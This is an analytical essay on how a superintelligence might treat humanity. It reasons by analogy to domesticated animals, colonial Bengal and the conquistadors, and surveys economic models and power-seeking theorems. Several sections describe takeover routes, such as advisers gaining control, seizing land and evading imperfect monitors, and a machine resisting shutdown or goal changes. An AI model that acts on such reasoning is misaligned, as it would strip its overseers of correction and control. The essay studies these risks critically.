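Horses also needed land to feed them. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode calculate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that farm animals kept for work ate the output of about 22 per cent of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. At the peak in 1915, feeding the country's horses and mules took about 93 million acres. Once tractors could do the ploughing, farmers could use that land to grow crops for sale. They could keep fewer horses by breeding fewer foals and selling the older animals. According to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, the remaining work animals mostly pulled light machines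 such as planters by the mid-1950s.

The American horse population has since recovered somewhat. Cowboy Way puts it at about 10 million today, and other estimates are lower but still well above the 1960 figure. People now keep most of these horses for sport and companionship.

The case of horses is a warning for human workers, but horses owned nothing and could not vote. People whose labour lost its value could still live on savings, on shares in the companies that owned the machines, or on a pension they had voted for. That protection would last only as long as the government enforced property rights and counted votes, so it would depend on who governs.

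### The goldfish and other pets

People in China have bred goldfish for about a thousand years. The ancestor is a drab carp that occasionally produces red or golden offspring, which tend not to live long because herons can see them easily. During the Song dynasty (960–1279) people kept the coloured fish in ponds, where they were safer. Some of these were Buddhist ponds, where believers released fish as an act of mercy. Later keepers moved goldfish into tubs and bowls, where they could choose which fish bred together. They selected for double tails, missing back fins, fleshy growths on the head, and eyes that point at the sky or sit above large sacs of fluid. Goldfish reached Europe in the seventeenth century.

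A goldfish can live for more than twenty years, but many die young in small bowls because waste builds up in the water and oxygen runs low. Rome banned round goldfish bowls in 2005. Most owners mean well but misunderstand what the fish needs. Son could reasonably reply that a superintelligence would not make that mistake.

Goldfish breeders are a harder case for him. They knew more about goldfish than anyone, and they used that knowledge to produce fish that see badly and swim awkwardly, because they liked how they looked. A keeper can be expert and affectionate and still shape an animal to suit their own tastes. If a superintelligence kept people because it enjoyed some quality in them, it might want more of that quality than was good for them.

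Human affection has helped some animals multiply. There are up to a billion dogs in the world, counting feral ones, and Our World in Data found that together they weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. Wolves, the closest relatives of dogs, killed farmers' sheep, and people exterminated the wolves across much of Europe and the United States.

### Gorillas and tourists

Russell chose gorillas to illustrate dependence on a more intelligent species, and one kind, the mountain gorilla, has done fairly well under that dependence. Virunga National Park gives a world total of 1,063 mountain gorillas, with 459 in the Bwindi-Sarambwe forest and 604 in the Virunga mountains, up from 458 in the Virungas in 2010. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official says that preliminary results of a new census show further growth.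 The counts call for some caution, because an expert on the animals pointed out in The Conversation that the Bwindi results were released without the usual review by other scientists.

Staff follow many of the Virunga gorillas daily, remove snares and treat the animals for respiratory disease. Tourists pay for much of this work, and villages near the parks receive a share of the money so that the people who live beside gorillas have a reason to want them alive.

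Tourism has also changed the gorillas' lives. An assessment reported in allAfrica's *Uganda* found signs of stress, changes in diet, and attempts to herd the gorillas towards places convenient for visitors. The gorillas' numbers are growing, but ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026) reports that the forest at Bwindi is not expanding.

Eastern lowland gorillas belong to the same species as mountain gorillas, are equally intelligent, and live nearby, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The lowland gorillas' numbers fell steeply after war in the 1990s brought armed groups and miners into their forests. In August, Rhein-Zeitung's *Studie* (2026) reported hopeful signs only for mountain gorillas.

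### Whom fishing quotas are for

A fishing quota is perhaps the nearest thing to governing the resources of an animal population, because officials decide in advance how many fish may stay in the sea. The usual starting point is a simple model of growth:

growth per year = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the weight of the fish stock, K is the weight it would reach if nobody fished, and r is its growth rate when it is small and has plenty of food. The stock grows fastest at N = K/2, because a very small stock has few fish to breed and a full one has no room to grow. If K is 100,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, a stock of 50,000 tonnes adds 10,000 tonnes a year, and a fleet can catch that amount every year without shrinking the stock. Fisheries scientists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield. Fishing at this level kills a fifth of the population each year and keeps it at half its natural size.

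The main American fisheries statute, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, directs managers to aim for "the greatest overall benefit to the Nation", with particular attention to food and recreation. It also directs them to take account of marine ecosystems, but it does not count the interests of the fish themselves.

Even this self-interested care can fail when the people who benefit are impatient. In 2007, the international commission for Atlantic tuna allowed a catch of 29,500 tonnes of eastern bluefin, although its scientists had advised about half that. It cut the limit to 12,900 tonnes by 2011, and the stock recovered. Much of the gain went to the fleets, as the commission raised the limit above 40,000 tonnes for 2023. Humans ruled on the same terms might be numerous and secure as a population but have no protection as individuals.

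### Bengal under the East India Company

Unlike these animals, human societies have had taxes, debts and markets for a stronger party to take over, and Bengal is one of the clearest cases. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, whose side had lost the battle of Buxar the year before, granted the English East India Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The grant allowed a trading firm owned by shareholders in London to tax more than 20 million people.

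Robert Clive, who arranged the grant, sent the directors a forecast that September. He expected revenue of 25 million rupees a year. The company would spend 6 million on civil and military costs, pay an allowance of 4.2 million to the nawab, Bengal's nominal ruler, and send 2.6 million in tribute to the emperor. That would leave a profit of 12.2 million, almost half the revenue.

The Company's staff could not have run Bengal's economy and at first did not try. Indian officials continued to assess and collect the taxes under a deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan. The Company had previously paid for Bengali cloth largely in silver. Now it spent much of the surplus tax revenue on cloth to sell in Europe, so Bengal's taxpayers were in effect paying for exports that brought Bengal nothing in return.

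After the rains failed in 1769, famine spread through Bengal. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though some historians put the deaths much lower. Hastings also told the East India Company's directors that net revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768. Collectors had kept it up partly by making surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. The Company did not cause the drought, and Bengal had suffered famines under earlier rulers, but the Company kept collecting taxes. Many of its officers hoped to make a fortune and go home. A ruler who expected to tax the same villages for decades would have had more reason to let them recover, which is the idea behind Mancur Olson's stationary bandit.

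In 1772 the East India Company ran short of money and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament granted it and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, the first of several laws that tightened control of the Company until the Crown took over its territories in 1858. Parliament could restrain the Company even though Bengalis under Company rule could not dismiss it. A superintelligence that nobody could remove would have no comparable authority above it, unless other machines of similar ability played that part.

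Bengal also suggests that an outsider may not need to understand an economy to govern it. The Company took final authority over the revenue while other people continued to collect it. A machine might likewise gain control of a tax system long before it could design one.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a machine could take over much of the world from a weak starting position. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and defeated the Aztec empire in two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannon.

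Kokotajlo attributes these conquests to both technology and skill in strategy and diplomacy. He argues that steel and gunpowder gave the invaders an advantage but did not make them invulnerable. He thinks their skill came from experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never faced Europeans. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. On this view, a struggle over AI might set some humans against others who have AI advisers. The side with the advisers could win and then find that the advisers were in charge.

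Many readers objected that disease was responsible for the conquests. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a history textbook, credits smallpox with the fall of the Aztec capital as much as arms and strategy. Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped Cortés and Pizarro, but replies that smallpox struck after Cortés had already held the emperor hostage and fled the city, that it also killed his local allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. Even an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its people would have vastly outnumbered Pizarro's 168 soldiers, though losing so many people, including its leaders, may have reduced its ability to resist by far more than nine-tenths. The essay's case is therefore stronger for Afonso than for Pizarro, but Afonso took ports and left the great inland empires alone.

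The small size of the Spanish force is also misleading. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Peoples who resented Aztec rule had their own reasons to fight. This weakens the claim that a tiny force defeated an empire, but it makes the case more relevant to AI, because the Spanish later imposed their authority on these same allies. At first they ruled much as the Company did in Bengal, keeping local rulers in place and taking over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. People who accept a machine's help against a rival could end up like the Tlaxcalans, who helped the Spanish destroy the Aztec empire and then became Spanish subjects.

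Kokotajlo chose his cases because they were dramatic successes. To his credit, he found Afonso after predicting from the other two that there would be a similar conqueror at about that time. But a search for conquerors misses those who failed. Afonso could not take Aden in 1513, and Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. With these failures included, a modest advantage seems to bring victory only sometimes.

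Both sides in all these wars were also equally intelligent. The conquests therefore show that a society can lose control of its affairs to an equally intelligent opponent, but not what a large gap in intelligence would add. They also don't show that the weaker side would have time to learn. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet, later destroyed four columns of their reinforcements but could not retake his capital.

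### What predicts how the weaker side fares

Animals of similar intelligence have fared differently, so the size of the gap in intelligence does not decide how the stronger party behaves.

| Animals | Did well in numbers | Did badly in numbers | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle and aurochs | Cattle, 38% of mammal weight | Aurochs, extinct since 1627 | Farmers could control cattle |
| American horses and mules | Over 25 million in 1920 | About 3 million in 1960 | The tractor |
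| Eastern gorillas | Mountain gorillas | Eastern lowland gorillas | Guards and tourist money, against war and mining |

The gap between the animals and humans was about the same in each row, so it can't explain why humans decided so differently, though it may explain why they were in a position to decide.

Usefulness and competition for resources better explain how stronger parties have treated weaker ones. Cattle, horses and mountain gorillas multiplied while people could get something from them, and wolves and forest animals declined where they competed with people for sheep or land. Horses both worked for people and consumed cropland, and their numbers collapsed when their work became worth less than the land. But humans also control the lives of the most useful animals most closely, and the East India Company took such an interest in Bengal because the region was rich.

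Concern for animals also affects how people treat them, but it is uneven. People protect gorillas and pamper dogs but eat pigs, which seem to be about as intelligent as dogs. Campaigners have sometimes extended concern to animals of little use to people. The turtle recoveries that Scripps News describes took fifty years of work in some 80 countries, and those efforts were most needed where people had already done damage.

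These conclusions rest on a few cases chosen after their outcomes were known, and someone with a different theory could choose different ones. Humans are also the stronger party in every case, so usefulness and concern may have mattered only because of human tastes, which a superintelligence might not share. Competition for land and energy is more likely to apply to a superintelligence too, because instrumental convergence does not depend on tastes.

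## Economic models: would a superintelligence trade, tax or seize?

People could offer a superintelligence work, goods or money, whereas cows cannot bargain with a farmer. Economists have long studied when a strong party gains more by accepting such offers than by taking what it wants. We can use their models to work out what a superintelligence would do only by assuming it has certain goals and alternatives. People who argue over the models disagree mostly about the alternatives.

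### Why nobody hires ants

A common objection to the idea that a superintelligence might trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, estimated what ants' labour would be worth. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, but she allowed $5 because ants would need more than bare subsistence to give up foraging. A colony that strips the carcass of a small marsupial in three weeks moves about 70 g a day, which she guessed is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. By comparison, human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. Ants would be even more useful for jobs that people can hardly do, such as clearing the insides of pipes, and people would also benefit if ants agreed to leave their kitchens.

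Force would get us almost none of this. We can kill ants and take their crumbs, but that wouldn't get our pipes cleaned. Grace concluded that the main obstacle is communication. We can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it, and an ant may not remember a bargain for five minutes. A superintelligence could talk to us, and it wouldn't have to explain its deepest ideas to offer a simple deal such as "go over there and we won't kill you".

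She conceded that, while ants can do many things people can't, machines may eventually do everything people do, and humans would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She added that machines might become powerful before then, so there might be a period when they could overrule us but still had uses for us.

Readers attacked this part of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that trade with ants would need four things: communication that took few resources, ants that kept their bargains, tasks they could do reliably, and no technology that could do the same tasks with fewer resources. He expected the last condition not to hold for humans. Another reader thought that a machine which kept people only for their usefulness would inevitably phase them out. Someone answered that AI still depends on people for everything, and that nobody had explained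 how it would end that dependence.

The readers also argued about whether a weaker party can charge for getting out of the way. If poison costs $20 and the ants will leave for $1, the householder saves $19 by paying. But if the ants believed the householder's threats, the householder would not have to pay anything. One reader thought that people would treat ants clever enough to name a price as trespassers demanding a ransom. People with something to offer could still get very little for it if the other side can make threats.

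### Comparative advantage

Yudkowsky's last condition seems to conflict with a famous result in economics. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. What matters is comparative advantage, the ability to make something at a lower cost in other goods forgone. Imagine a machine and a person who can each spend a day on engineering designs or on repairs:

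| | Designs in a day | Or repairs in a day | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the person works alone and divides her day equally between designs and repairs, she makes half a design and one repair. If she instead does two repairs and sells one to the machine for two designs, she ends the day with one repair and two designs. The machine would have given up five designs to do that repair itself, so it is three designs better off. Any price between half a design and five designs per repair leaves both better off, even though the machine is 100 times better at designing and ten times better at repairs.

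This calculation counts each party's time but leaves out the land and energy they use. Suppose that the resources needed to feed, house and warm the person for a day could instead run another machine for an eighth of a day. In that time the machine would do 2.5 repairs, while she does two in a full day. If she has to buy her food and energy in competition with people who run machines, a day's supply will cost her about 2.5 repairs, or 12.5 designs. She can earn at most ten designs a day, because above that price the machine would do its own repairs. She is still better off repairing than designing, as Ricardo's result implies, but she cannot live on her pay.

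Comparative advantage does not guarantee any minimum level of wages once machines can use the same land and energy as people. Ricardo's arithmetic applies only if both parties continue to exist. American farm horses similarly stopped being worth the cropland needed to feed them.

The person would do well if she owned enough land and energy. With twice what she needs, she could live on half and rent out the rest for 12.5 designs a day, more than she ever earned from repairs. But she would need somebody to make the machines pay the rent.

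### A little sunlight

In 2024 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the whole planet, in answer to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius of 6.4 million metres. The sun's light at that point is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the Earth's distance from the sun, 150 billion metres. The Earth therefore receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the light. Machines that had surrounded the sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

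Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which is about the same fraction. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay. Nor could you expect to sell him a biscuit for $77, unless he valued it that much and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people would have to turn their share of sunlight into something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light, and Yudkowsky thought it would be rather odd if they could.

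Some readers objected to the choice of billionaire. One estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, over a million times the sum in question, so it would have been right to predict that he would spare something for the less fortunate. Others replied that he gives to causes he chooses himself, and that Earth would be one of a vast number of possible causes. Another reader pointed out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, and that people grant such requests more readily than requests for a gift.

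These objections are about motives. If a superintelligence cared about people even slightly, it would matter a great deal that it could spare Earth at little sacrifice. But the objections don't refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim that the small sacrifice gives the machine no reason to spare Earth unless it has some wish to, or somebody can make it.

### Thompson's model: punishment and rivals

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more optimistic, even though he assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. His paper *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) borrows from a thought experiment of Bostrom's. The machine needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson works through four cases, each of which removes some protection that humans had.

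In the first case, the machine chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and humans can still punish it. If it steals, they decide whether to take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine, a limit on its electricity or the loss of its internet access. They will do so only if the punishment costs them less than the theft did. The machine can predict this, so it trades when the threat is credible and steals when it isn't. If punishment costs 60, humans will punish a theft of 100 but not a theft of 40, so a clever machine might steal 40 repeatedly. Thompson accepts that humans would tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime, though in a longer game they might punish a small theft at a loss to discourage the next one.

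In the second case, no government can punish the machine, but several equally strong superintelligences each hold their own territory. If the local one takes everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's territory. A patient machine will therefore take only some of the zinc. Thompson calls this a "market for theft" and borrows the logic from Charles Tiebout's 1956 work on local governments that compete for residents.

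This protection is weaker than it looks, because people who move can't take zinc deposits or farmland with them. Thompson also assumes that the rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. If all the machines would take the same amount, people would gain nothing by moving. The machines could also agree not to compete, and Thompson notes that people would then in effect face a single ruler.

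### A single ruler who can wait

The third case is closest to the goldfish bowl. One superintelligence rules, and nobody can punish it or leave. Thompson bases this case on Mancur Olson's stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes everything because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and drives off the others has a reason to leave enough for next year's harvest.

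The machine's choice depends on three quantities:

- S is what it gets by seizing everything now.
- T is what it gets by taxing in each period, leaving people enough to make it worth their while to produce.
- s is what it gets in each period after a seizure, when people have little reason or ability to produce.

It also has a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values a gain next period relative to the same gain now. The total value of each policy is then:

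taxing for ever: T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

seizing: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Thompson doesn't assign numbers to these variables. If, for example, S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the threshold is 70/95, or about 0.74. A machine with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 300 and seizing at 145, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are 60 and 105, so it seizes. It doesn't pay for zinc in either case, because it can collect the zinc as a tax.

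Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient. It has no natural lifespan and can restore itself from backups, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He warns that researchers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals might make a powerful system more destructive. That seems right about a system that already rules, but a system with no interest in the future would also have less reason to seek power.

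Even a patient machine has little reason to protect tax revenue beyond next year if it expects a newer model to replace it then. Fast growth has a similar effect. A machine that does not care when its paperclips exist would still prefer zinc now if it could use the zinc to build factories that make more. With the numbers above, if its investments grew by more than about 36 per cent a period, it would do better to seize everything and invest it, however patient it was. Anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive in an explosion of growth therefore has less reason to expect it to tax rather than seize.

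Thompson suggests that the machine might even limit its own power. A ruler who promises a fixed tax rate, or a fair hearing before any confiscation, gives people reason to invest more and can end up richer than one who promises nothing. European monarchs sometimes accepted parliaments for this reason. But people must believe the promise, and nobody could punish the machine for breaking it. The machine would only lose future production, and the prospect of that loss was already keeping it from seizing everything before it made the promise.

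Thompson also considers enslavement, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, medical care and education wherever these raised output. He thinks the owner's self-interest would protect enslaved people from gratuitous cruelty. But it would not protect them from cruelty that raises output, such as the whippings slave owners in the Americas used to make people work harder.

### What the land would earn without people

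The model includes what people produce after a seizure, but not what machines could produce with the land, energy and minerals that people had been using. Suppose, in an example that is not part of Thompson's analysis, that S is still 100 and T is still 30, but machines would earn 40 a period from those resources. Seizing then brings in 100 at once and 40 in every later period, while taxing brings in 30 each period. Seizing brings in more in every period, so it is the better choice however patient the machines are.

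| Yield per period after a seizure | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 40 | None is high enough |

The stationary bandit protects his subjects only if they are worth more to him than whatever would replace them. Olson's human rulers could take this for granted, because no king could farm without peasants. Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that the same would be true for machines. A superintelligence could mine its own zinc, he argues, but its processing power would be better used on interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to people. The same reasoning applies to the machine that gives up five designs for every repair. But the argument assumes a fixed number of machines, so it does not apply to an owner who can build another one on the miners' land.

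Thompson's numbers may be about right as long as machines still need people to run factories and power stations. But a patient superintelligence could spend its tax revenue on building replacements for those people, and seize everything once the replacements were ready.

Thompson discusses a superintelligence that needs nothing from people, and he expects it to have little reason to steal. It might still pollute their air or water, and he suggests that people could bribe it to stop. It is unclear what they could offer, since by assumption the machine does not rely on anything they make. He does not discuss a superintelligence that wants people's land but has no use for their labour.

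### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth case, the machine has only one chance to take from people, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. He adapts the case from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The humans move first. Expecting the machine to steal any large surplus, they produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal.

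The machine can now leave the humans alone or pay them in advance for goods that do not exist yet. If working elsewhere is worth 40 to it and the zinc is worth 50 on delivery, it will pay in advance when its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.8 (40/50). The humans deliver because the machine would otherwise take what little they had. They don't need to organize a general strike for this to happen, since nobody wants to grow a crop that somebody else will seize.

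Thompson describes this as the bleakest of his cases, but it is not obviously the worst for the humans. If the machine is patient enough, it pays them in full for their zinc, while the subjects of his single ruler pay taxes for ever and get nothing in return. The people selling zinc do better because they can refuse to produce it, whereas he gave the ruler's subjects no choices. The result therefore assumes that the machine can take goods but cannot force people to work, which is hard to reconcile with what he writes about slavery. It also assumes that the machine lets people keep the land they live on.

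Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is impatient. If the machine can replace people, the worst outcome doesn't require impatience.

### Two economies that don't trade

A superintelligence could also ignore the human economy instead of taxing or robbing it. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach this result in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* by modelling how money circulates. Their model assumes that the total amount of money never changes, that each person or machine always divides its spending in the same proportions, and that each cares only about its average benefit in the very long run.

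Under these assumptions, buying better products from someone else can leave the buyer worse off. Suppose a woman gets ten units of benefit from every dollar she spends on making things for herself and 15 from every dollar she spends on a machine's products, while the machine spends all its money on her products. If she buys nothing from the machine, she eventually holds all the money and gets ten units for every dollar in the economy. If she spends everything on the machine's products, each of them ends up with half the money, so she gets 15 units on half the dollars, or 7.5 for every dollar in the economy. In the model, she should buy from the machine only if its products are at least twice as good as her own.

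Cai and colleagues then consider two machines and two people. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either machine than from either person. The machines therefore have no reason to buy from the people, and any dollar a person spends on a machine's products never returns to the people. People who look far enough ahead stop buying from the machines because they would otherwise run out of money. In every equilibrium, the machines and the people trade only within their own groups, so the people gain nothing from superintelligence.

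People whose goods did not sell would normally cut their prices until a dollar bought more from them than from a machine, at least for some kinds of work. Cai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the machines always give better value for money. They also assume that people place no value on enjoying the machines' products in the years before their money runs out. They propose to add discounting and a growing money supply in later work, and either might change the result.

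Even so, the model shows how a superintelligence could ignore us without hostility. The people in it are no worse off than before the machines arrived. But they don't buy land or energy, and the machines don't need either, so the machines can't displace them by competing for these resources, the way people displaced wild mammals.

### Machines that make more machines

In the models so far, a machine chooses what to do about humans. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes show how an economy could end up serving machines without any machine choosing that outcome. They imagine firms that each own one machine. The machine's software divides the firm's output between new machines and goods for people, and every new machine carries a copy of the same software. People own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets.

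The machine that serves people best makes one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its electricity to make consumer goods. Suppose a copying error produces software that makes 1.01 copies. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to buy the faulty machines, so firms have no reason to give these machines much electricity and they don't spread. If buyers can't read the software at all, the faulty machines sell for the same price as the good ones and multiply faster. Further errors that favour copying spread in the same way, until machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero.

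One might expect imperfect monitoring to give a result somewhere in between, but Ely and Szentes prove that it does not. In their model buyers see the number of copies that a machine made, plus a random error of up to some amount a in either direction. An honest machine makes one copy, so any reading between 1 − a and 1 + a looks normal. A machine that makes h copies passes inspection with probability G(1 + a − h), where G is the probability that the random error is below a given size. Even if the market destroyed everything that failed inspection, the number of surviving copies would be at least:

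h × G(1 + a − h)

The faulty software spreads if this number is greater than 1. As an illustration, suppose the random error is at most 0.1 and follows a triangular distribution, with small errors more likely than large ones. Software that makes 1.01 copies then fails inspection 0.5 per cent of the time, which leaves about 1.005 surviving copies. After 1,000 generations it would be about 140 times as common. Better monitoring catches this software but not software that makes fewer extra copies, because as the extra copying shrinks, the risk of failing inspection falls much faster than the advantage in numbers.

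This happens only because extreme errors are very rare. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability density of the error falls smoothly to zero at its limits. If errors near the limit were as common as any others, even a tiny amount of cheating would carry a proportional risk, and their proof would not work for accurate monitors. People in the model also cannot rewrite the software or reinstall a trusted copy. They keep supplying all their electricity as their consumption falls towards zero, although real people would probably cut the power well before that.

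Something like this could begin without a superintelligence. The machines in the model do not plan anything or wish to harm people, and people legally own everything throughout. Unlike Thompson's machine, these machines do not weigh taxes against seizure, so an argument based on the ruler's self-interest does not apply to them.

### Property rights for machines

Thompson asks what would happen if the law could not restrain a superintelligence. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, ask how to change the law before that point, while AI systems are at about human level. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they expect such systems to be misaligned by default and argue that existing law makes conflict with them more likely. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. Companies already have these rights, and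 Salib and Goldstein point out in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that nation-states do too.

The argument begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. For example, peace might be worth 3 to each side, while a side that attacks alone gets 4, its victim gets 0, and each gets 1 if both attack. Attacking then earns a side 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other permanently, even though the conflict would be damaging.

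A promise of peace does not change these payoffs. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, this peace would hold only under narrow assumptions, and a small shift in the balance of power could end it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* also finds that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would have little effect.

Contracts would change the payoffs by allowing many small deals over a long time. If trade adds 1 to each side's payoff in every period, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, peace brings each side a further 10, and attacking a peaceful partner for a payoff of 4 no longer makes sense. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the way trade between countries tends to promote peace. Peace is still not guaranteed with these numbers, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Britain and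 Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily with each other.

An AI system would also need to trust the law, and it might reasonably doubt that a legislature that gave it property would let it keep the property in a crisis. Courts would have to decide who had signed a contract when a thousand copies of the same software were running, and whether a copy made later had to honour it. Legislators could probably settle such questions, as they did for companies, but a law they could repeal the next year would do little to reassure an AI system that feared destruction.

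The argument is also weakest for the most capable machines. The gain from trade depends on people having something to sell. If machines could produce it all themselves, the extra 1 would disappear and attacking would again beat peace by 4 to 3. Rights granted early might still help if machines and people came to rely on the same courts and registries, and these became hard to replace. Thompson's model gives some support to granting rights early, since restraint is the better choice in it for as long as machines need human production.

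Even a peaceful outcome might not leave people with much. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* presents property and contract rights for AI as a basis for better economic results, perhaps including growth on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution. But machines that can own land can also outbid people for it. The woman in the repair example could lose her home to a buyer that broke no law and paid full market price. If she had no other property, she would then need work that machines could do with fewer resources. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, a human legislature could still tax the machines and pay her a pension, but it would be taxing the richest owners in the country, who could hire better lawyers and lobbyists than anyone else.

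## Whether it would seek control, or be handed it

Most of these economic models assume a machine that already has power over people and predict what it would do next. Thompson's single ruler, for instance, already controls the territory it taxes. A machine could gain that power by seeking control against its builders' wishes. Or people could hand it one job after another until they could no longer take the jobs back.

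### Reasons to want control

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took care to prevent this. In 2012 Nick Bostrom developed this argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some aims would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

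Suppose a central bank has a machine whose only goal is to keep inflation at 2 per cent. More data and computing power would improve its forecasts. If the legislature dismissed it, its successor might miss the target. If the legislature raised the target to 3 per cent, inflation would almost certainly not stay at 2. The machine therefore has a reason to acquire data and computing power, avoid dismissal and oppose the new target, even though it has no ambition or ill will. Other reasons could outweigh these. For example, if it expected to lose a fight with the legislature, it might do better to obey and argue its case.

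### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put part of this argument in mathematical form. They consider an agent that moves between states of the world, receives a reward in each, and always takes the best course of action for its rewards. They measure a state's power by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many different sets of rewards. Money brings power in this sense because it helps with many goals, while a prisoner in a locked cell has little power.

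A simpler example than theirs shows the idea. The legislature has voted to dismiss the machine, which can accept or refuse:

```
            ┌── accept ──── switched off
dismissal ──┤
            │              ┌── low prices
            └── refuse ────┼── full employment
                           └── a strong currency
```

Suppose the machine cares only about which of the four final states it reaches, and values them all differently. It could rank them in 24 ways, and being switched off comes first in six of these. In the other 18, the machine does best by refusing shutdown. If the value of each state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best outcome it can reach is worth 0.5 on average if it accepts and 0.75 if it refuses. Refusing therefore also gives the machine more power in Turner's sense.

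Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one choice leads to a copy of every option that another choice does, plus others, most sets of rewards favour the choice with more options. Many environments in which someone can switch the agent off have this structure, because "off" is a single state and staying on leads to many others.

### What the theorem leaves open

Engineers who train a machine to accept dismissal are trying to get one of the six rankings, not picking from all 24 at random, and the theorem gives no probability that they will fail. The theorem is also about agents that always choose perfectly. Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to systems that learn their behaviour in training.

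Even for a perfect agent, the choice that leads to more power is not always the best one. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one move leads to a state with power of 3/4 and another to a state with power of 2/3. But the second move is twice as likely to be the best one, because seeking power can be a detour. A traveller can fly to more places from London than from Manchester, but someone in Manchester who wants to go to Dublin has no reason to travel to London first.

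In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more options later. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity.

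Both are right about the theorems, but the tendencies that Gallow did find would be enough to cause trouble at a central bank. An agent that preserves its desires will resist a new inflation target, and an agent that prefers to have more choices later will resist dismissal. Turner's paper also succeeds as a reply to people who thought that only a machine with human instincts would seek power.

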